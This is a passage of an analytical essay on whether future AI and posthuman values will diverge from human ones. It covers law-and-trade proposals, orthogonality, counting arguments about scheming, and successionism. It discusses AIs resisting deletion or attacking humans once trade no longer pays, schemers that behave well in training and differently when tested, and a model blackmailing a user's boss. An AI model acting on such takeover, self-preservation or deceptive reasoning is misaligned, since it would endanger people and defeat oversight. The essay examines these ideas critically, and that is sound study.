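He applies this to robots in two periods. While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, both can prosper by trading. Later, when humans have few useful skills to offer, they will be like someone choosing a country to retire in. They will need the robots to respect their property, and their "retirement income" should then buy them a comfortable but not central place in a very rich world. If humans owned 1% of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, their share would be ten times the size of today's whole economy.

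That calculation assumes that human property keeps its value and that nobody takes it. Hanson admits that newcomers could be a threat if they voted to overturn the law or were unhappy enough to revolt. One reader of his post objects that fair markets have existed only where people stopped the powerful from cheating, so a shared law would have to prevent any group from gaining central control. Another asks why engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law would not also give them other good values.

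The second question shows that Hanson's contrast between law and values is less sharp than it looks. A robot might obey the law because breaking it would leave the robot worse off, in which case it will stop obeying once that is no longer true. Or it might respect the law for its own sake, but then it shares a value with humans, and developers have to find a way to instil that value. Hanson's main contribution is to greatly shorten the list of values that humans and machines must share.

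### Contracts and property for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) turn a similar idea into a legal proposal. They consider AI that can do most human work, pursues some goals its owner does not want, and has some chance of escaping human control. Under present law, such an AI is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40%, it is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with 80% overlap, so the owner will want to delete or reprogram it. The AI then has a reason to resist, and also to disable police and governments, because they would side with the owner.

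They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AIs'.

| | AIs keep the peace | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

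If the AIs keep the peace, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If the AIs attack, humans get 1 by attacking too and 0 otherwise. The AIs face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

Threats of punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing to lose. A legal right not to be deleted would not help much either, because it makes the AI better off only by making humans worse off. *Beyond Control*, a summary of the proposal, explains that the AI would wonder why humans should keep such a promise once it became inconvenient. A contract not to destroy each other would also fail, because after a breach nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit.

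Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, though they think AIs probably would not need the vote. Humans might give an AI computing power to use for its own goals in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides better off. The benefits could add up over many years, and Salib and Goldstein wrote in the abstract of a 2024 draft that "the gains from trade far exceed those from war". An AI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines.

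Suppose future trade raises the value of mutual peace in the table from 3 to 5 for each side. Attacking a peaceful partner brings only 4, so neither side wants to attack first. But a side that expects an attack does better to fight, which brings 1, than to stay peaceful, which brings 0. Trade can therefore keep the peace only if both sides expect peace. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could help create this expectation by giving everyone an obvious arrangement to settle on.

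Corporations already have such rights, and the Institute for Law & AI's summary of the proposal adds nation-states as an example. These precedents show that courts can deal with nonhuman owners. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the people who run corporations and states have human motives and can go to prison. Salib and Goldstein also note that countries that depend on each other economically tend to go to war less often. But trade does not reliably prevent war even among humans. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other and still went to war in 1914.

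### When the strong no longer need the weak

The most serious objection to relying on law and trade is that they may protect the weak only while the weak are useful to the strong. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans could be worth trading with even after AI surpasses them at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 programs or inspect 10 buildings in an hour, while a person can write one program or inspect one building. The AI gives up 10 programs for each building it inspects, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person 5 programs for each inspection, both of them gain.

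The economic principle of comparative advantage shows that trading with a weaker partner can be better than not trading, but it doesn't show that trading is better than taking what the partner has by force. A person uses land, food and energy. If these could run a machine that did ten times the person's work, an unscrupulous AI would gain more by taking them than by trading. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but their work was mostly no longer worth the cost of their feed.

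The AIs' incentive to attack depends on how much humans add to production. Suppose humans and AIs at peace produce 100 units a year, of which the AIs keep 60. If the AIs could produce only 50 by themselves, they would never gain by attacking. If they could produce 95 by themselves but would lose everything in a failed attack, they would gain on average by attacking once their chance of success exceeded 60/95, or about 63%. Technical progress is likely to raise both the amount that AIs can produce alone and their chance of winning, so an agreement that is stable one year may not be ten years later.

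Salib and Goldstein accept much of this. They say that some future AIs may need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them, and they limit their proposal to AIs within a wide range around human ability. They expect such AIs to predominate for some time. The rights they propose might shorten that period, though, because an AI that can own property can also buy computers, hire people and make itself stronger. They argue that the incentive to trade would outweigh this danger. That may be true of an AI that expects to keep needing human partners, but it is much less convincing for one that expects to outgrow them.

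Hanson suggests a different reason for powerful robots to respect humans' property. If robots use the same law among themselves as with humans, robbing humans might weaken the law that protects the robots' own property. Workers respect retired people's savings for partly similar reasons, since a government that seized pensions might seize other things next. This incentive would protect humans even if they had nothing to sell, but only if the robots could not easily make an exception for them. Powerful groups have often made such exceptions. The Cherokee won a case in the United States Supreme Court in 1832, and six years later the government forced most of them off their land while leaving intact the law that protected settlers' property.

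Hanson's argument also requires many separate robots that need protection from one another. Salib and Goldstein think the first AI with human-level ability could plausibly act as a single decision-maker, even if millions of copies were running, because the copies would share goals. Such an AI would not need courts to settle disputes among its copies.

An AI that keeps the peace because it benefits from trade may stop when it no longer needs anyone, but a truly corrigible AI will still refuse to seize power. Law and trade could therefore protect people from fairly capable AIs while developers learn to make corrigible ones, but they cannot replace corrigibility once AI is much stronger than humanity.

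### Whether the same arguments cover augmented humans

Corrigibility is not an acceptable standard for augmented humans, because it would be wrong to require a person with an implant to let others kill her or rewrite her values. Carlsmith observes that ordinary people resist both and yet are not trying to wipe out humanity. A government that insisted on being able to correct augmented people through their implants would have the power that Rafferty fears.

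The case for law and trade is stronger for augmented humans than for AI, at least at first. Nobody would own them, and they would already have property, contracts and votes to lose. Most would have families and friends among ordinary people. A single enhanced person could not easily copy herself and would have little chance of seizing power alone. Many human goals are easy to satisfy, and someone who wants a good home and interesting work would gain little from conquest.

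People could throw this advantage away. When Hanson asked his students what should happen if he chose to become a robot, they said he should lose all his human privileges. A law like that would put peaceful augmented people in the position of the AI that expects deletion. It would make cooperation worth much less to them and give them a reason to resist.

The objection about the weak becomes stronger as the gap in ability grows. Enhanced people who no longer needed ordinary workers would gain less from trading with them, and could use their votes and wealth to change the law. Being human would not guarantee restraint, since human settlers took Cherokee land. An emulated brain would be even more like an AI, because it could copy itself and might have little use for anything ordinary people sell. Whoever ran the emulation could also delete it, so without legal rights it would have the same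 reason as an AI to strike first.

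## The case that AI values will stay close to human ones

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that advanced AI will have values alien to humans. Some think a very intelligent machine would recognise bad goals and drop them. Others expect a machine that learns from human writing to pick up human values along with knowledge. Still others argue that machines lack the drives that make animals fight for power.

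### Two senses of intelligence

The usual argument for danger starts from the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be outside human control. It adds the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that "intelligence" means something different in each claim.

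People who predict a loss of control imagine a machine that exceeds us in almost every kind of thinking, which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving any given goal. Müller and Cannon accept both claims, but deny that a loss of control follows from them, because each uses "intelligence" in a different sense.

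The argument works only if "intelligence" means the same thing in both claims, so they try each meaning in turn. Suppose first that both claims are about general intelligence. A man whose parents raised him to count grains of sand could still ask whether this was worth doing. A machine that surpassed people in almost every kind of thinking should be able to ask the same about its own goal, and might change it as a result.

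Now suppose both claims are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, is already superhuman in this sense, but it is harmless because it cannot consider anything beyond the board. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version that can. It works out that it could win by bribing its opponent or killing everyone, and that it cannot win if somebody switches it off. Yet the same machine is supposed never to realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why its thinking should stop short of such conclusions.

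The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims because every kind of thinking can serve some goal. He agrees that the Go machine could consider whether keeping promises is better, but says it need not conclude that keeping them is better. For comparison, greater intelligence makes a being less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the machine will correctly conclude that keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins.

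Häggström, like Bostrom, expects that a machine that reflected on its goal would usually keep it. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would judge any new goal by the number of paperclips it led to. In one odd exception, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI changes its goal, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first AI would then agree, because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

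This is a good answer for a machine with a single fixed goal, but Häggström admits it is partly circular, because it assumes such a machine is possible. People usually revise an ambition because it conflicts with something else they care about. The man who counted sand could reconsider because he would also know boredom, friendship and pain. Reflection can therefore improve the goals of a mind that already has some decent values, but it is much less clear how it would help a mind with none.

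### Whether a machine would discover what is right

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, and people and machines can discover moral facts much as they discover facts about physics, a mind without decent values might still acquire them. A superintelligence might find out that killing people is wrong and stop wanting to do it.

Häggström points out that this requires more than realism. A sufficiently intelligent being must also be able to learn the moral truths, and knowing them must lead it to act on them. The last requirement draws on moral internalism, whose strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges they ought to do something has some motivation to do it.

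In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in the foundations of ethics, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, the share who held both would be

0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 27%

Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true share is probably lower.

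Dung argues that even the two views together would not make a superintelligence safe. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, not a prediction about how intelligent beings behave. Internalists can accept that a professor might write excellent books on ethics but feel no inclination to behave well. They would say that when he calls killing wrong, he does not mean it or does not fully grasp the concept. A superintelligence might likewise call killing wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply only that its judgement had been insincere, which Dung says "is not comforting".

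Müller and Cannon treat moral insight without moral motivation as an extra assumption that needs defending, and they ask whether an AI with no motivation would be dangerous at all. But the AI in Dung's example does have a motive to make paperclips, even though it has none to be good.

Rescuing the argument would require showing that a mind cannot become superintelligent without caring about morality. The philosopher Peter Railton comes closer. He suggests that learning to notice a situation's moral features and learning to notice its other features depend on each other, and he points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, an AI with no moral sense might be worse at much else. Dung replies that this concerns the ability to tell right from wrong, which an AI could have without caring about morality.

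Other possibilities lie between complete freedom of goals and a single true morality. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with suggesting that superintelligent minds might drift towards one of several stable sets of goals. If so, developers could not choose an AI's goals freely, but they could try to start it near a good set.

Häggström doubts that morality will prevent a catastrophe, but thinks the possibility should lower anyone's estimate of the risk. Someone who would otherwise put the risk at 20%, but sees a one-in-four chance that morality will remove the danger, should lower the estimate to 15%.

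If greater intelligence leads to better moral values, amplified people and emulated brains would improve morally as they became more intelligent, just as AI would. But they would move towards correct values, which might not be human ones. Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires producing as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on this would convert all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which it would spare our galaxy.

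### Whether intelligence and goals are related in practice

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a more modest claim in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a blog post from early 2023. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but doubts that this would happen easily. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, so the orthogonality thesis suggests that intelligence and goals are unrelated. Aaronson instead proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", on which they are loosely related. He acknowledges that some brilliant people care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that much.

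His main evidence is education. He argues that it has helped people get what they want and has also improved what they want, widening their sympathies and leading to the abolition of slavery. He thinks that anyone who believes intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice cannot regard education as a means of moral improvement. He also treats the Second World War as a test of his thesis, arguing that the more moral side won partly because it attracted better scientists.

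The war is a poor test, because many of those scientists were Jews who had fled Nazi persecution, and the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union. The point about education is stronger, but education works on people who already feel some sympathy for others. A pamphlet against slavery could move a reader who dreaded losing her own children. Reading would improve an AI in the same way only if it already had something comparable for the pamphlet to appeal to.

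Aaronson estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. In a later post about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares, and that the least he could do was update his views.

### What AI learns from human writing

Moral arguments may have something to appeal to in today's language models because, as Carlsmith pointed out, the models learn human concepts before developers shape their conduct. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), arguing that a model absorbs human values together with human knowledge.

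A language model learns by predicting the next words in billions of texts. It is far more likely to continue "Killing innocent people is" with "morally wrong" than with "a type of motor sport", because that is how people write. Most authors condemn crimes and propose actions that their readers will find acceptable, so a model that predicts their writing will tend to do the same. Heylighen says that a very intelligent model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

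He also thinks intelligence could not work without values. Suppose an answer is 500 words long, with 10,000 words to choose from at each place. The number of possible answers is

10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰

No computer could compare every possibility, so a language model needs a way to select what is relevant. It learns this from human writing, where people's values influence what they mention. Heylighen concludes from this that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

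He is right that these models are very different from a machine that takes every instruction literally. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects to assuming, without argument, that a superintelligence would have a primitive understanding of morality or of human instructions. Like Carlsmith, it adds that slightly wrong goals need not lead to catastrophe.

However, an AI can know a value without holding it, just as a con man may understand trust better than his victims do. Human writing includes the words of con men, murderers and propagandists, and a model that predicts text well must be able to predict what they would say. The same books also contain plenty of support for conquest, so even a model that faithfully absorbed human values might absorb some very bad ones.

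How a model uses what it has learned also depends on later training, which for leading systems usually includes reinforcement learning. This strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Dung notes that a system can become very good at earning almost any reward, however pointless. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of playing as their designers intended. He leaves open whether a system could acquire all the abilities of a superintelligence by pursuing such a reward. If it could not, having those abilities would place some limits on a system's goals.

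Heylighen concedes that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can train models not to do such obviously wrong things. But if models need that training, learning from human writing alone does not keep them from choosing immoral means. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also learned from human writing.

At best, this argument is somewhat reassuring about AI whose motives come mostly from human texts. It is much less reassuring about AI that learns mainly by trial and error. It does not apply to augmented people, because their values do not come from training.

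### Counting the goals that fit the training

Pessimists often reply that training on human writing cannot help much, because far more bad goals than good ones would fit the same training. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of this argument: if there are many more possible Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

Carlsmith used this pattern in his report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training to pursue its own aims later. An AI that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour now will help it later. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn a high reward, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers the looser argument that scheming deserves substantial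 weight because there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, show that the same reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to fail at addition. In a real experiment, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, but the network saw only 992 problems in training. An enormous number of functions give the right answers to those 992 problems and arbitrary answers to the rest. If training chose one of these functions at random, it would get a new problem right with probability

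1/19,999 ≈ 0.005%

Trained networks do far better than this, even though bad solutions exist. Researchers have found such solutions by deliberately rewarding networks for failing on examples outside the training set. In one test, ordinary training produced a network that classified 98.5% of new examples correctly. Other networks with similar internal settings fitted the training examples almost perfectly but got less than 53% of new ones right, when guessing would have scored 50%.

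Belrose and Pope also question the idea that an AI has a hidden goal behind its behaviour. They use the example of a frog that snaps at flies, which are usually the only small black dots in the air. The frog's survival does not depend on whether it is "really" aiming at flies or at dots, and Belrose and Pope doubt that the question has a precise answer. They see an AI's goals as a way of describing its behaviour, so they think people can largely predict those goals from the behaviour in its training data. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

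Some defenders of counting arguments answer that they never meant to give every goal the same weight. Training seems to favour simple solutions, so they weight each goal by its simplicity. Suppose that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its weight. A goal ten bits longer than the intended one then gets only 1/1,024 of its weight. But 1,024 such goals together weigh as much as the intended goal, and a million of them would easily outweigh it. This version of the argument could be correct, but it depends on what counts as simple for a neural network and how strongly training favours simplicity, both of which researchers only partly understand.

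The comparison with addition is also weaker than it looks. A network that has learned the wrong rule for addition gives wrong answers when researchers test it on new problems, but a schemer that knew it was being tested would answer correctly whatever its goal. Similarly, a frog that aims at dots behaves just like one that aims at flies until somebody throws black pellets into the air.

One reader of the essay mentions an experiment that gives some support to both sides. A program trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Researchers corrected this by moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training rounds. This worked because they knew which two goals to separate, but developers of a superintelligence may not know which of its goals only seem to match the intended ones.

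Belrose and Pope have therefore refuted a simple argument for expecting alien goals, but they have not shown that human ones are likely. Their figure of 0.1% seems much too confident. They also make some brief points about how networks learn. One is that networks tend not to change their output sharply in response to small changes in input, whereas a schemer must do so when it sees a chance to escape. These points are reasonable but untested on anything like a superintelligence. And if goals are only descriptions of behaviour, an AI that behaves very strangely in new circumstances will have strange goals.

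### Machines without evolved drives

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks people wrongly assume that intelligence brings a desire for control. When he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he wrote on Twitter that few of the smartest scientists and engineers want to be leaders. He expected that AI assistants would not want to take over unless developers made them want to.

Heylighen argues that AI has not gone through the evolution that gave animals their drives to survive and dominate. A living body dies if it stops rebuilding itself from food and energy, so natural selection left animals with hunger, fear and pain, which steer them away from whatever might kill them. Because animals also competed for scarce resources, many evolved a drive to dominate others. If the electricity failed at a data centre, he writes, the AI would just stop and do nothing to restore the supply. People select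 AI systems for usefulness, so he worries less about rebellion than about flattery, as when a chatbot encourages a user's delusions.

This is a good reason not to expect AI to want power for its own sake. But instrumental convergence does not require that desire, because power is useful for most goals. Even one of LeCun's scientists, with no wish to lead, might take charge of a laboratory if that were the only way to finish her experiment.

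Heylighen replies that no agent could carry out a plan to remove every obstacle to its goal, because no computer could work through all the possibilities. The agent would have to consider rust, termites, software bugs, earthquakes and every living person, and then work out how its remedies affected one another. For example, replacing wood with metal would stop the termites but increase the rust.

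That rules out a perfect planner, but a dangerous one need not be perfect. Heylighen's own example of chess shows this. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences. Chess programs examine only a tiny fraction of these and still beat the best human players. Heylighen himself says that animals and language models manage by using what they have learned to focus on promising steps. An AI could do the same when it tried to acquire money and computers, just as companies do without listing everything that could go wrong.

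His argument that competing values can restrain one another is more persuasive. A hungry animal stops eating when it hears a twig crack, because fear takes over. Language models have also absorbed many conflicting values, so they may be less likely than the paperclip machine to pursue one aim regardless of the consequences. But developers have commercial reasons to build agents that keep working on a task despite distractions. In 2023, Aaronson thought it entirely plausible that AI would remain a tool, no more able to plot against people than Windows 11. Companies have since built agents that plan and act over many steps, so it is harder to count on AI remaining a tool.

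If LeCun and Heylighen were right, AI would be harmless, but its values would not necessarily be close to ours. A machine that has never felt hunger, pain or love for a child might have less in common with us than an animal does. Augmented people and accurately emulated brains would then be the greater danger, because they would keep the drives that evolution gave humans. Heylighen also stresses that AI gets its goals from its users, some of whom want power. A mind that merged human and machine could combine a human desire to dominate with the machine's abilities, even if the machine alone had no such desire.

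## The case that being succeeded by different beings need not be a loss

Future minds may well have values unlike ours, but some writers think this need not be a tragedy, even if no humans remained. People who accept or welcome succession by AI are called successionists. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many others dislike that idea but hope humans will turn themselves into posthumans, as Altman does with his proposed merge of humans and AI. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), successionist ideas have gained momentum in recent years. Their supporters give quite different reasons, so an objection to one may not apply to another.

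### Descendants who differ from their ancestors

The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" and saw them as "ourselves in more potent form". In a 1988 book, he described people replacing themselves with digital emulations of their own minds. In his view, machines would inherit the world much as children do, and parents have always had to accept children whose values they find odd.

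Robin Hanson adds that values can change without AI. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which emulated brains do most of the work, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites it alongside Moravec's. Hanson warns readers that they will often find their descendants' habits wrong, just as earlier generations would have found modern habits wrong.

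Small changes could add up to a very large one. Suppose that each generation keeps 99% of the values of the one before. After n generations the surviving share is

0.99ⁿ

If each generation kept 99% of the previous generation's values, about 37% of the original values would remain after 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years, and less than 1% after 500. Real values do not disappear at a steady rate, and some, such as love for one's children, seem very durable. Still, values could diverge radically in a future without any AI, without anyone ever noticing a catastrophe.

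But slow change has the advantage that each generation can bring up the next, argue with it and recognise most of itself in it. AI might bring as much change in a few years. Being related to our successors would not be much comfort either. When the computer scientist Richard Sutton suggested to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring, Patel answered that the Nazis were human too. Anyone would be alarmed about handing power to the next generation if they learned that it would be made up of Nazis. Patel added that good parents don't plan their children's careers but do try to make them honest and unwilling to do harm. If AIs are our children, their makers have more reason to worry about their values.

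### Whether succession is inevitable

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has an argument that does not depend on kinship. He thinks succession will happen whatever people feel about it.

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
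4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that either AI or humans augmented by AI will succeed us. Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument, but the first, that humanity has no common view of how the world should be run, gives the conclusion less support than Sutton needs. Countries that disagreed about nearly everything still agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so they might restrict superintelligence without sharing such a view. That would be much harder, because AI is far more useful than those chemicals.

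Even a correct prediction of succession would not show that it is good. Everyone dies eventually, but nobody treats this as a reason to die sooner. Sutton gives other reasons for optimism. He ranks the arrival of designed minds with the formation of stars and the origin of life, and in a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he urged people to embrace it with courage and pride. NUS News reports that he expects it to be an "unalloyed good" for the world, though he told Patel that some outcomes would be bad. He also said he was open to change because he thought the present situation was pretty bad. Patel replied that a Russian unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s should still have asked what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it.

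Sutton agrees that change should be voluntary, but this conflicts with his claim that succession is certain, since people can only consent to something they can refuse. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a superintelligence to rule over humans permanently. He did not want this, but he saw no way to stop it and feared that everyone might die instead. Teslo objects that even such hopeful visions leave people little say over their own future. An employee of an AI company has more influence over that future than almost anybody else, so by giving up he could help make his prediction come true.

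### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

Elon Musk attributes a more provocative view to Larry Page, one of Google's founders. In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he had once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports Musk as saying that Page thought this would be fine as long as AI survived, and that Page called him a "speciesist" for objecting. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains the word as caring more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI. This is only Musk's account, and it helped his case, so Page may have meant something milder.

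Musk's position is not entirely clear. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes a post from 5 October 2026 in which he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers thought he was endorsing the replacement of humanity.

The philosopher Peter Singer made the idea of speciesism famous in his defence of animals. He argued that a being's suffering matters equally whatever its species, and that ignoring it because the being is not human resembles racism. By the same reasoning, if an AI could suffer and enjoy its life as people do, its lack of human DNA would be a poor reason to disregard it.

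This is a strong argument that conscious successors would have moral standing, meaning their interests would matter for their own sake. But it doesn't support the conclusion Musk attributes to Page. Someone who counts humans and machines equally has as much reason to object to killing humans as to deleting machines. Similarly, racial equality would not make it acceptable for one race to wipe out another.

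Some people also deny that a preference for humans needs any defence. In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who study us and conclude that this part of the universe would be better without us. He thought we should ask any human tempted to agree whose side they were on. Similarly, a mother doesn't have to prove her daughter is more valuable than other children before rescuing her from a fire. This attachment justifies protecting humanity, but not cruelty to machines, just as the mother may not push other children into the fire. It also gives an impartial observer no reason to think a world of successors would be worse.

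### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants AI to replace us only if it is a "worthy successor", one so much more capable and morally valuable than people that they would want it to take over. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium Faggella held on the idea in New York in September 2025. He compared consciousness to a flame that humanity carries, and asked why we shouldn't let AI carry it if AI could take it much further and have joys that humans cannot imagine.

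In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) reads Faggella as arguing that humans have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once believed something similar but no longer does. The astronomer Martin Rees came closer to agreeing on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, in an episode whose title says we should step aside if the machines are conscious. He thinks the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a far more varied future, rather than losing our species. Part of the appeal is practical. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, identifies four speakers who think AI could carry life from Earth to places where human bodies could not survive.

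Faggella's position is more demanding than the one Musk attributes to Page, because a machine that only computed digits of pi would presumably not qualify. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also notes that he explicitly opposes tormenting or destroying humans, although his position allows for their replacement. It is hard to get from the successors' greater worth to their having a right to the future. Faggella has written of minds that stand above humans as humans stand above rodents. But if Buchanan is right about enhanced people, greater abilities would not give the successors stronger rights than humans have. Even if the successors had a higher moral status, as Agar thinks possible, humans would not necessarily have to help create them.

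Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to rank species from the point of view of the universe. But conscious successors' lives would be valuable to them too. Her objection is therefore a stronger reason to protect the people who already exist than to think a world without humans would have no value.

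### Whether the successors would feel anything

The case for a worthy successor fails if the successor has no experiences. Most experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that computers capable of experience were possible in principle. One argument for this view starts with a hypothetical case in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. She behaves exactly as before, and it is hard to believe that her experience vanishes with any particular neuron, so perhaps the final, wholly artificial brain is conscious too. Sceptics can answer that experience might fade gradually or might require living tissue.

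This argument is about a copy of a human brain, so we can infer little from it about AI with a very different design. According to *Unpicking Extinction*, some supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, claim that unconscious minds are unlikely to win because they would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. Bostrom's account of competition among digital minds suggests that the winners might instead be minds that save resources by not being conscious. Neither side has direct evidence, because nobody has observed such a competition.

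Uncertainty about consciousness is a reason for delay even for somebody who cares only about the successors. Suppose that their civilisation could flourish for a billion years. A century spent finding out which machines are conscious would cost

100/1,000,000,000 = 0.00001%

of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of conscious successors by more than one part in ten million. The calculation leaves out the possibility that humanity destroys itself while it waits. If the risk of that were 1% a century, the research would have to improve the odds by about 1%, which still seems a modest requirement when so little is known.

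### Roden's idea of wide descent

David Roden neither celebrates posthumans nor condemns them in advance. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), he claims only that technical change could, over time, cause descendants of present humans to stop being human. Transhumanists, by contrast, recommend such change. John Danaher explains in an article for IEET that they want technology to make people much longer-lived, cleverer and happier.

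Roden uses "descendants" to mean more than children. He thinks a biological definition is too narrow, because posthumans might be AIs, artificial organisms or uploaded minds. He therefore introduces the Wide Human, a worldwide system of people and their languages, institutions, tools and domestic animals. Anything, even a toothbrush, belongs to this system as long as it depends on the system to keep functioning and contributes something in return.

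Wide descent includes anything that a part of this system produces by a technical process, and anything that such a product then produces. If engineers build an AI and that AI designs another, both are wide descendants of humanity, even though no human designed the second.

Roden's disconnection thesis says that a wide descendant becomes posthuman if technical change allows it to leave the human system and live independently, or if it descends from something that has already left. This is like a farm animal going feral, except that no part of the human system has ever been technically altered so that it can function outside the system. Today's AI does not qualify, because people build it, maintain it and supply its electricity. A group of machines that mined its own metals and built its own chips and power stations might qualify.

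The definition does not mention values or intelligence. A superintelligence with alien goals would not yet be posthuman if it still needed our power stations. Emulated people who had settled on Mars and supported themselves there might be posthuman even if they kept every human value. Roden also imagines people who share thoughts through a technology so rich that they stop using language. They would lose an ability central to human society and gain one we have no concept for, and they might slowly separate from everyone else without becoming more intelligent.

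### The posthuman impasse

Roden thinks we ought to judge what we may create, because our technology could lead to posthumans and the stakes are enormous. But we may be unable to judge beings so unlike us, and it would be irresponsible to consider only the effects on humans. He calls this double bind the posthuman impasse.

Even if we knew what posthumans would want, most ethical theories might be hard to apply to them, because these theories assume individuals who can feel pain, make plans and have lives that go better or worse for them. A swarm of linked machines might have experiences but no sense of being a self. Samuel's principle that value is value to someone would be hard to apply to such a swarm, because its experiences might not belong to anyone in particular.

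Roden doubts that there is a human essence, a set of properties that every human must have, because biology explains species by their histories and not by fixed natures. If he is right, we can't judge each kind of posthuman by which of those properties it has lost. But he also finds reason for hope. If humans have no fixed nature, nothing guarantees that posthumans would remain incomprehensible to them, and technology might even produce go-betweens who could think in both human and posthuman ways.

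Roden also argues that nobody could work out the important features of posthumans beforehand. Nineteenth-century logicians such as Frege and Boole helped to make programming languages possible, but nobody at the time could have predicted how those languages would affect the world. People could find out what the process produced only by letting it run. He concludes that, since we have an interest in judging posthumans, we have an interest in creating them or becoming posthuman ourselves.

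### Whether Roden's way out is reckless

Roden argues that caution can't mean banning every technology with uncertain long-term effects, because that rule would forbid nearly everything, including giving up technology, which could itself be disastrous. A more sensible rule would require some evidence of danger, but he thinks we won't have that evidence until posthumans are almost here. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of his later book adds that precaution assumes we are in control, but we might not notice the transition to posthumans until it had already happened.

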